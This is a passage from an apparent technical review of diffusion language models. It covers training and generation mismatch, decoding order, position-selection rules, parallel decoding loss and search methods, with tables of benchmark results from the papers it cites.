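The two-step method is an earlier version of Asada and Miwa's training, so in this comparison correcting the pattern helped more than correcting the content. Blockwise fine-tuning is teacher forcing with blocks instead of single tokens. It does not correct the content mismatch, because the text before the block is always ground truth.

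Further tests support the idea that the pattern matters. Accuracy was highest when training and generation used the same block size. When Sun and colleagues let the model see the text after the block during training, the advantage over ordinary fine-tuning disappeared. A model that sees later text in training may learn to copy answers from it, but that text won't exist yet when the model generates.

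However, the scores without fine-tuning are low. *Match the Canvas, Not Just the Answer* reports 76.1% on GSM8K for LLaDA with the same 128-position canvas and blocks of 32. Differences in prompting or scoring could explain the gap. Blockwise fine-tuning clearly beat ordinary fine-tuning under Sun and colleagues' conditions, but it may help less with a model that already does well.

### Training on complete generations

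He, Renz and colleagues (2025) found in *MDPO* that a diffusion model can reach a correct answer and then lose it. The diffusion model LLaDA predicts a complete text at every step, so researchers can check its answer before it finishes. With 256 steps and no blocks, LLaDA's final answer was correct for 18.2% of 500 MATH problems. For another 9.8%, it reached the correct answer at an intermediate step but finished with a wrong one.

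He, Renz and colleagues attribute these losses to the mismatch between training and generation, but some may have other causes. With 256 intermediate predictions, a model has many chances to reach a correct answer by luck. EOS overflow could also contribute, because it severely affects LLaDA when the model generates without blocks.

Their method, MDPO, uses reinforcement learning. The model generates answers with the same schedule it follows in use, and a program checks the prediction at each step. Training then favours steps that improve the answer or lead to good later predictions. MDPO addresses both content and pattern because the model works from its own tokens in a realistic order. To save computation, He, Renz and colleagues train only on problems where the original model found a correct answer and then lost it, about 10% of the data.

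The table shows the percentage of correct answers with 256 steps on a canvas of 512 positions. In the game Countdown, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. Diffu-GRPO is an earlier reinforcement learning method.

| Training | MATH, blocks of 128 | MATH, no blocks | Countdown, blocks of 128 | Countdown, no blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4 | 18.2 | 20.7 | 38.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 41.8 | 25.4 | 28.6 | 49.6 |
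| Diffu-GRPO | 40.2 | 20.6 | 40.1 | 58.9 |
| MDPO | 42.8 | 26.2 | 70.7 | 71.1 |

On MATH, MDPO was only about 1 point better than ordinary fine-tuning. Its gains on Countdown were much larger, but there the model also stopped writing out its reasoning and gave a direct answer within ten steps, which leaves less time for errors to build up. The Countdown results therefore don't show that the model became better at handling its own mistakes in long answers.

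### Masking a token again

Plain masked diffusion cannot change a token after placing it, so any mistake stays in the model's input until the end. He, Renz and colleagues propose a decoding rule, separate from MDPO, that can mask such a token again. The rule tracks the highest confidence the model has had in any prediction at each position and masks the positions where that value is lowest. Suppose the decoder keeps a token with a confidence of 0.4 because the alternatives are even less certain. If the model later predicts other tokens with a confidence of 0.9, the rule can mask the doubtful token so that the model predicts that position again.

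The rule needs no training, but its effect on accuracy varies. For the original LLaDA with 256 steps, it raised accuracy on MATH by 1.4 points when generating in blocks and by 1.0 point without blocks. For the MDPO model on Countdown, it raised accuracy from 70.7% to 73.4% with blocks but lowered it from 71.1% to 57.4% without them.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic DLM+*, explain mathematically why masked models have trouble recovering. Let B be an upper limit on how far the model's partly finished text has drifted from the kind of text it saw in training. After the next step, the limit becomes

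ηB + ρ

where ρ is the most that one step can add and η is the share of the earlier drift that remains. In a masked model, η is about 1 because the model can't repair its earlier tokens. If training replaces tokens with random words instead of masks, the model learns that any visible token might be wrong, and η falls below 1. With ρ = 0.01, the limit after 100 steps is 1 if η is 1. If η is 0.9, the limit never exceeds 0.1. Added up over all T steps, the limit grows with T² in a masked model but only in proportion to T in a model that can repair its text.

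These limits do not predict the actual errors because they assume the same ρ for any number of steps. A model that takes more steps places fewer tokens at each step and may make fewer mistakes. Random replacement is harder to learn than masking, so Jiang and colleagues replace some tokens with words of similar meaning and others with random words.

They compared models with about 100 million parameters that generated texts of 1,024 tokens. The table shows how improbable the texts are under GPT-2 Large, measured as perplexity, where lower is better.

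| Steps | Masked model | Masked model that can mask tokens again | Semantic DLM+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 76.5 | 72.6 | 64.4 |
| 256 | 64.2 | 62.4 | 62.7 |
| 512 | 50.7 | 50.8 | 41.9 |
| 1,024 | 43.0 | 41.3 | 34.4 |

The plain masked model improved with more steps, so any harm from accumulated errors was smaller than the benefit of placing fewer tokens at a time. Masking tokens again helped only slightly. Semantic DLM+ did better at most settings, but its decoder also penalises repeated and similar words, and the models differ in their training, so it's unclear from this comparison how much of the advantage comes from repairing mistakes.

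### Is the effect larger than in left-to-right models?

None of these studies compares exposure bias in diffusion and autoregressive models of the same size. Asada and Miwa argue that diffusion makes it worse, because a mistake can affect predictions across the whole text instead of only those that come later, but they did not measure the difference. Diffusion could also reduce exposure bias, because a diffusion model may need fewer steps than the text has tokens, and some diffusion models can replace a wrong token. Even for autoregressive models, researchers disagree about how large the effect is.

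A fair test should not penalise a model for writing a different but equally good answer. Researchers could use a trained model as the source of "true" text, as He, Zhang and colleagues did in 2019, so that they know the correct probabilities. They could then train an autoregressive model and a diffusion model of equal size on that text and measure how much worse each model's predictions get on its own text.

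## Can a diffusion language model fill in words in the wrong order?

Yes, a poor order can lead to a worse answer, because a trained masked diffusion model can give the same text different probabilities depending on the order in which it fills in the words. At each step, the decoder chooses both a position and a token, whereas a left-to-right decoder chooses only the token. Even with one token per step, ten empty positions can be filled in more than 3.6 million orders, so choosing the order is also a search problem.

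### Why the order matters

A perfect model that fills in one token at a time would give a text the same probability in every order, according to Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models*. For two words a and b, the chain rule gives

P(a) × P(b | a) = P(b) × P(a | b)

A trained model makes these four predictions separately, so they are not guaranteed to be consistent. Suppose a model has two empty positions for the German translation of "Thank you". While both are empty, it assigns a probability of 0.6 to "Danke" and 0.4 to "Vielen" at the first position, and 0.7 to "Dank" and 0.3 to "schön" at the second. Once it has filled either position, it assigns 0.9 to the word that completes "Danke schön" or "Vielen Dank" and 0.1 to the other word.

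| Output | Left to right | Right to left | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danke schön | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 |
| Vielen Dank | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 |
| Danke Dank | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.42 |
| Vielen schön | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

The most probable output is "Danke schön" when the model fills in the words from left to right and "Vielen Dank" when it fills them in from right to left. The model's predictions contradict each other. The left-to-right column implies a probability of 0.58 for "schön" at the second position, but the model gives it 0.3 there when both positions are empty.

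Kim (2026), in *Path-Dependent Denoising*, measures the disagreement as the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. For "Danke schön", this is log(0.54/0.27), or about 0.69. In a longer text, the gap between any two orders is the sum of such terms, one for each swap of neighbouring steps used to turn one order into the other.

Kim's analysis is theoretical, but trained models do make inconsistent predictions of this kind. Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, found that models ranging from BERT-base to the much larger UL2-20B make predictions that no single joint distribution could produce. Like diffusion models, these models were trained to fill in masked words. Some orders are also harder to learn than others. *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (2025) reports that models predict text less accurately the further their training order is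 from left to right.

### What counts as a search error

Whether a decoder has made a search error depends on the order used for scoring. A decoder that returns "Vielen Dank" in the example has made a search error under the left-to-right scores, but not under the right-to-left scores, which make it the most probable output.

*DUEL* (Turok, Schiff and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate the exact log-probability of a text under a decoder that chooses positions by a fixed rule. The calculation replays the decoding of that text. At each step it applies the rule, adds the log-probabilities of the text's actual tokens at the chosen positions, and fills those tokens in. The rule allows only one order for each text, so the usual sum over every possible order is unnecessary. A search error is then well defined, but only for a particular model and rule.

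Multiple-choice answers are usually scored with a lower bound that assumes a random order. When Turok and colleagues used the decoder's own rule instead, LLaDA's accuracy rose on all six tests, by up to 9.7 percentage points.

### Three rules for choosing a position

Most decoders first fill the positions where the model seems most certain. *Lookahead Unmasking Elicits Accurate Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes three common measures of certainty: the highest token probability, the margin between the two highest probabilities, and low entropy, which means the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens. The three can disagree, as in this example.

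| Position | Token probabilities | Highest probability | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55, 0.30 and fifteen of 0.01 | **0.55** | 0.25 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 0.45 and eleven of 0.05 | 0.45 | **0.40** | 2.01 |
| 3 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | **0.69** |

Each rule would fill a different position first. The bold figures mark its choice.

Zhang and colleagues give a reason to fill in easy positions first. An early mistake affects every later prediction, so uncertain choices are better left until more of the text is in place. They assume that a model's error at a position grows with the entropy of its prediction there, and that each error adds a share λ of itself to later ones. Up to a constant factor, their upper limit on the total error then weights the entropy at step t of T by (1 + λ)^(T − t). With λ = 0.1 and ten steps, entropy at the first step counts about 2.4 times as much as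 entropy at the last.

The easiest positions to fill may contribute little to the answer. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Analysis of Decoding Biases in Masked Diffusion Models*, tested LLaDA on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, with 256 positions and 256 steps. The highest-confidence rule filled positions near both ends of the sequence first, then worked inwards. It often filled in the answer before the reasoning, while the model was still uncertain about the answer.

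The rule also favoured trivial tokens, such as line breaks, full stops and "the". They made up nearly 40% of its choices, compared with about 20% for Qwen2.5-7B, an autoregressive model. This share stayed high throughout decoding, so the rule must have put more trivial tokens in the finished texts as well as changing the order in which positions were filled. To test whether this reduced accuracy, Huang and colleagues sometimes rejected a trivial token and made the decoder fill a different position. Accuracy rose steadily as they rejected more trivial tokens.

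Their remedy, UNCODE, multiplies the model's confidence at position i by two factors:

score = confidence × e^(−λi) × min(−log f, 10)

Here f is how often the predicted token occurs in general text, so common tokens get a lower score. The factor e^(−λi) gives positions further left a higher score. The table shows LLaDA's percentage of correct answers. HumanEval tests programming, and the average covers seven tests.

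| Rule | GSM8K | HumanEval | Sudoku | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random positions | 48.8 | 15.2 | 2.2 | 21.3 |
| Highest confidence | 59.1 | 27.4 | 23.8 | 33.6 |
| Largest margin | 58.3 | 32.3 | 26.6 | 34.5 |
| Lowest entropy | 60.9 | 28.1 | 1.6 | 29.4 |
| Highest confidence within blocks | 77.9 | 39.0 | 0.0 | 35.7 |
| UNCODE | 79.2 | 42.1 | 29.8 | 42.7 |

No single order suits every task. Generating the output in blocks helps with mathematics and programming but fails completely on Sudoku, where the clues for a cell can be anywhere in the grid.

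UNCODE's lead over blocks is smaller than it looks. Huang and colleagues chose λ separately for some tasks and set it to 0 for Sudoku, which removes the preference for positions further left. Without Sudoku, UNCODE averages 44.9 and blocks 41.7. On most other tasks they used λ = 0.25, so a position ten places further right needs a score about 12 times as high before weighting to rank equally. Most of UNCODE's gain over the plain confidence rule comes from this strong preference for left-to-right order. Without it, the average falls to 34.9, only 1.3 points above that rule.

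### Filling positions next to filled ones

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *Early Decisions Matter* that LLaDA can write backwards. On a canvas of 256 positions without blocks, the highest-confidence rule usually filled the last position first and then moved towards the prompt. Once the decoder fills a position, the model becomes more confident about the neighbouring ones, so the decoder tends to fill those next. The researchers call this proximity bias.

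*Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) reports a separate experiment in which masked diffusion models answered questions best when the relevant information was near the masked answer, wherever the answer was in the prompt. This suggests why neighbours matter so much.

More decoding steps made the text worse here, although they normally improve a diffusion model's output. With more steps, the decoder fills fewer positions at a time, so the first few end-of-sequence (EOS) tokens have more influence on the rest. EOS tokens filled an average of 99 of the 256 positions with 32 steps and 144.6 with 128 steps.

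Kim, Choi and colleagues added a small network with 5 million parameters that compares 32 random sets of positions and chooses one for the first step. They also made the decoder give EOS a lower priority in the early steps. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and the average across GSM8K, MATH, Sudoku and the number game Countdown.

| Steps | GSM8K, confidence rule | GSM8K, both changes | Average, confidence rule | Average, both changes |
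|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 46.6 | 56.8 | 44.8 | 47.6 |
| 64 | 32.1 | 61.3 | 39.7 | 50.2 |
| 128 | 23.3 | 61.0 | 37.7 | 52.8 |

With 128 steps, accuracy on GSM8K was 44.9% when the first positions were random, 49.6% when the network chose them, and 56.6% when the decoder only lowered the priority of EOS. Avoiding a bad start therefore accounts for much of the gain, and choosing a good one adds less. With 32 steps, the method also beat decoding in blocks, which averaged only 27.0. But decoding in blocks works much better with more steps, and it reached 77.9% on GSM8K in Huang and colleagues' tests.

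To test how much the beginning matters, Kim, Choi and colleagues generated many answers to each GSM8K problem from different starting positions. They then kept the first four steps of some answers and sampled the later tokens at random. When the original answer had been correct, 69.1% of the new answers were correct, compared with 36.1% when it had been wrong. Problem difficulty probably explains part of this gap, because more of the correct original answers come from easy problems.

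### Why fast models drift back to left-to-right order

Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Why Diffusion Language Models Struggle with Truly Parallel (Non-Autoregressive) Decoding?*, found that diffusion models often decode in nearly left-to-right order. They measured the share of steps at which the decoder fills the leftmost empty position, which is 1 for strict left-to-right order. Filling four positions in the order 1, 2, 4, 3 scores 0.75, because only the third step skips an empty position.

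| Model | Highest confidence | With Fast-dLLM | After training on long worked solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Dream | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

Fast-dLLM speeds up diffusion models by filling several positions at once within blocks. Although it is designed for parallel writing, it made the order more sequential. Li and colleagues explain that such methods fill in little of the later text until the beginning is stable.

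These scores are consistent with the backward order in *Early Decisions Matter*, because Li and colleagues ran LLaDA with blocks, which stop the decoder from starting at the far end. But blocks alone may not explain a score of 0.73, since filling the positions within each 32-position block in random order would give a score of only about 0.13.

The drift toward left-to-right order also has a practical benefit. LLaDA's accuracy was 71.9% in strict left-to-right order and 51.9% with the confidence rule, while Dream's was 78.2% with both. Filling in words in random order made the writing much less sequential, but accuracy on mathematical problems fell sharply.

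Li and colleagues attribute the drift mainly to the training data. They divided texts into segments and used an autoregressive model to measure how much the earlier segments help to predict each one:

log P(segment | prompt, earlier segments) − log P(segment | prompt)

A value near 0 would mean that a model could write the segments independently. The values were high for both web text and worked mathematical solutions, and they rose towards the end of the solutions. Further training on such solutions also made LLaDA's order more sequential, which supports the explanation. The change for Dream was only 0.01, but Dream started out as an autoregressive model and already wrote almost entirely from left to right.

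Li and colleagues then trained models on 103,000 examples, each containing several independent solutions that the model writes side by side. These models did better than models trained on ordinary long solutions, and their lead grew as the models filled more positions per step. They present this as a proof of concept. This method uses the extra speed to make more attempts, so the result doesn't show that a model can write a single solution out of order.

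### Staying close to the text without blocks

*Fast and Fluent Diffusion Language Models via Convolutional Decoding and Rejective Fine-tuning* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) explains why distant positions are risky. When the prompt asks who Abraham Lincoln was, the paper's model ranks words such as "president" fairly high near the prompt. About 25 positions away, it mostly predicts words repeated from the prompt or very common words. The model hasn't yet generated the text in between, so it falls back on words that could occur almost anywhere. The 100 most common tokens held around half of the probability at distant positions.

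Blocks avoid those positions, but they can lower quality when the number of steps is limited. Suppose a decoder fills 1,024 positions in 128 steps, or two blocks of 512 in 64 steps each. It fills eight tokens per step either way, but Seo and colleagues found that quality dropped sharply as they used more blocks. They suggest that smaller blocks give the decoder less freedom to choose which positions to fill. It also has to fill its eight positions within a shorter span, where the tokens are more likely to depend on each other.

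Convolutional decoding replaces the hard boundary with a gradual preference. It multiplies the token probabilities at position i by

sᵢ = tanh(uᵢ)

and then rescales them, where uᵢ is the number of filled positions within a set distance. A position with no filled neighbours in that range gets a weight of zero, and the weight rises towards 1 as the neighbourhood fills up. The method works on both sides of existing text, so it can also fill a gap from both ends.

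Seo and colleagues combined this with further training to discourage repetitive text at distant positions. On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, the combination scored higher than the other diffusion models they tested and used about a third as many steps as earlier work.

Convolutional decoding deliberately strengthens the preference for neighbouring positions that *Early Decisions Matter* identifies as a problem. The two results are compatible because the harm depends on where the decoder starts. Words filled in outwards from the prompt have useful context, but words filled in backwards from an EOS at the far end have very little.

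### The loss from filling several positions at once

Filling several positions in one step causes a separate loss, even with a perfect model. The decoder can mix words from different translations, as a one-pass translation model can, and produce "Danke Dank".

Zhang and colleagues measure this loss by how strongly the new tokens depend on each other, given the text so far. If "Danke schön" and "Vielen Dank" are the only translations and are equally likely, sampling the two words independently halves each translation's probability, a loss of log 2, or 0.69. There would be no loss if the words were independent.

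For two positions, this loss cannot exceed the entropy of either one. Filling in only near-certain tokens therefore keeps the loss at each step small, which is a good reason to choose tokens by confidence when filling in several at once. But this rule isn't always best over a whole text. *Walk fast but be careful* (2026) constructs a case where filling random pairs of positions works better than filling the lowest-entropy pairs.

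Using more steps reduces this loss but slows generation. *PIG* (2026) notes that filling k positions one at a time takes k passes through the model, while filling them together takes one. Checking the combined tokens and rejecting bad combinations can remove the loss completely, but Zhang and colleagues show that the expected computation grows exponentially with the dependence between the tokens. Neither remedy makes the model's predictions consistent across different orders.

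### Does more search help?

Beam search can compare several orders for filling in words and several choices of token. Shen, Feng and colleagues (2026) developed Order-Token Search, which compares both, in *Improving Diffusion Language Model Decoding through Joint Search*.

1. Start with K copies of the empty canvas.
2. Fill the next block of each copy in several ways, varying both the order and the tokens.
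3. Have the model guess the rest of the text. Then mask the new block again and measure how much probability the model gives to its tokens in that context.
4. Add this score to the candidate's earlier scores and keep the best K candidates.
5. Repeat until the canvas is full, then return the candidate with the highest score.

The table shows LLaDA's percentage of correct answers, averaged over canvases of 64 to 512 positions. Majority voting generates several answers and returns the most common one.

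| Decoder | GSM8K | MATH | Countdown | HumanEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence | 67.0 | 29.0 | 20.5 | 20.6 | 34.3 |
| Highest confidence with majority voting | 70.7 | 29.7 | 20.7 | 20.9 | 35.5 |
| Left-to-right beam search | 68.7 | 31.0 | 21.2 | 27.3 | 37.1 |
| Order-Token Search | 70.1 | 32.8 | 28.4 | 27.4 | 39.7 |

Widening the beam from 1 to 6 raised accuracy on Countdown from 16.0% to 29.3%. Majority voting over answers generated left to right reached 19.9% with about the same amount of computation.

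The result depends heavily on how the search scores partial texts. When Shen and colleagues scored all the blocks so far together, instead of adding up a score for each new block, the average fell to 32.6%. When they left the future blocks masked during scoring, it was 33.9%. Both averages are below the 34.3% that LLaDA achieved with the confidence rule and no search.

Shen and colleagues saw a more extreme failure when they scored each token using only the text already filled in, as in ordinary beam search. Searching over positions with this score still gave 79.2% accuracy on GSM8K with a canvas of 256, but searching over tokens gave 8.5%, and 0% on Countdown, despite using three times as much computation as Order-Token Search. The drop resembles wide-beam degradation. They attribute it to a mismatch between this kind of score and how diffusion models learn, but their accuracy figures don't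 show whether the bad outputs were too short, repetitive or wrong in some other way.

Lee and colleagues search only over positions. At each step, their method tries several sets of positions, looks one step ahead, and favours the set that leaves the model most certain about the whole text. They based this on a test with simple arithmetic, in which inserting a wrong token made the model less certain. In subtraction problems, for example, average entropy rose from 0.24 to 1.69.

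This method improved accuracy by up to 4 points on GSM8K and HumanEval and up to 8 on MBPP, another programming test. It worked best with only two or three candidates per step, which made decoding take two to three times as much computation. Its score may favor ending the text too soon, because an early EOS can also make the model very certain about the rest of the canvas.

Other methods search a tree of partly filled texts. *UnMaskFork* (2026) searches such a tree to use extra computation to improve answers. *Tree Reward-Aligned Search for TReASURe in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) picks an empty position at random, branches on its most probable tokens, and guides the search with a separate reward. A separate reward could help the search avoid outputs that the model scores too highly.

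Moderate search therefore helps diffusion models when the score is suitable, but these experiments provide little evidence about very wide searches. Order-Token Search used a beam width of at most six on Countdown, while the worst failures in translation appeared at widths in the hundreds.

We found no published measurement of exact modes in diffusion language models, so we don't know how often their decoders miss the mode or whether the mode is usually a good answer. If the rule for choosing positions is fixed, Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search should work in principle, because the score that Turok and colleagues calculate can only fall as the decoder fills in more tokens. Each rule would need its own search, and short canvases would be the easiest to start with.
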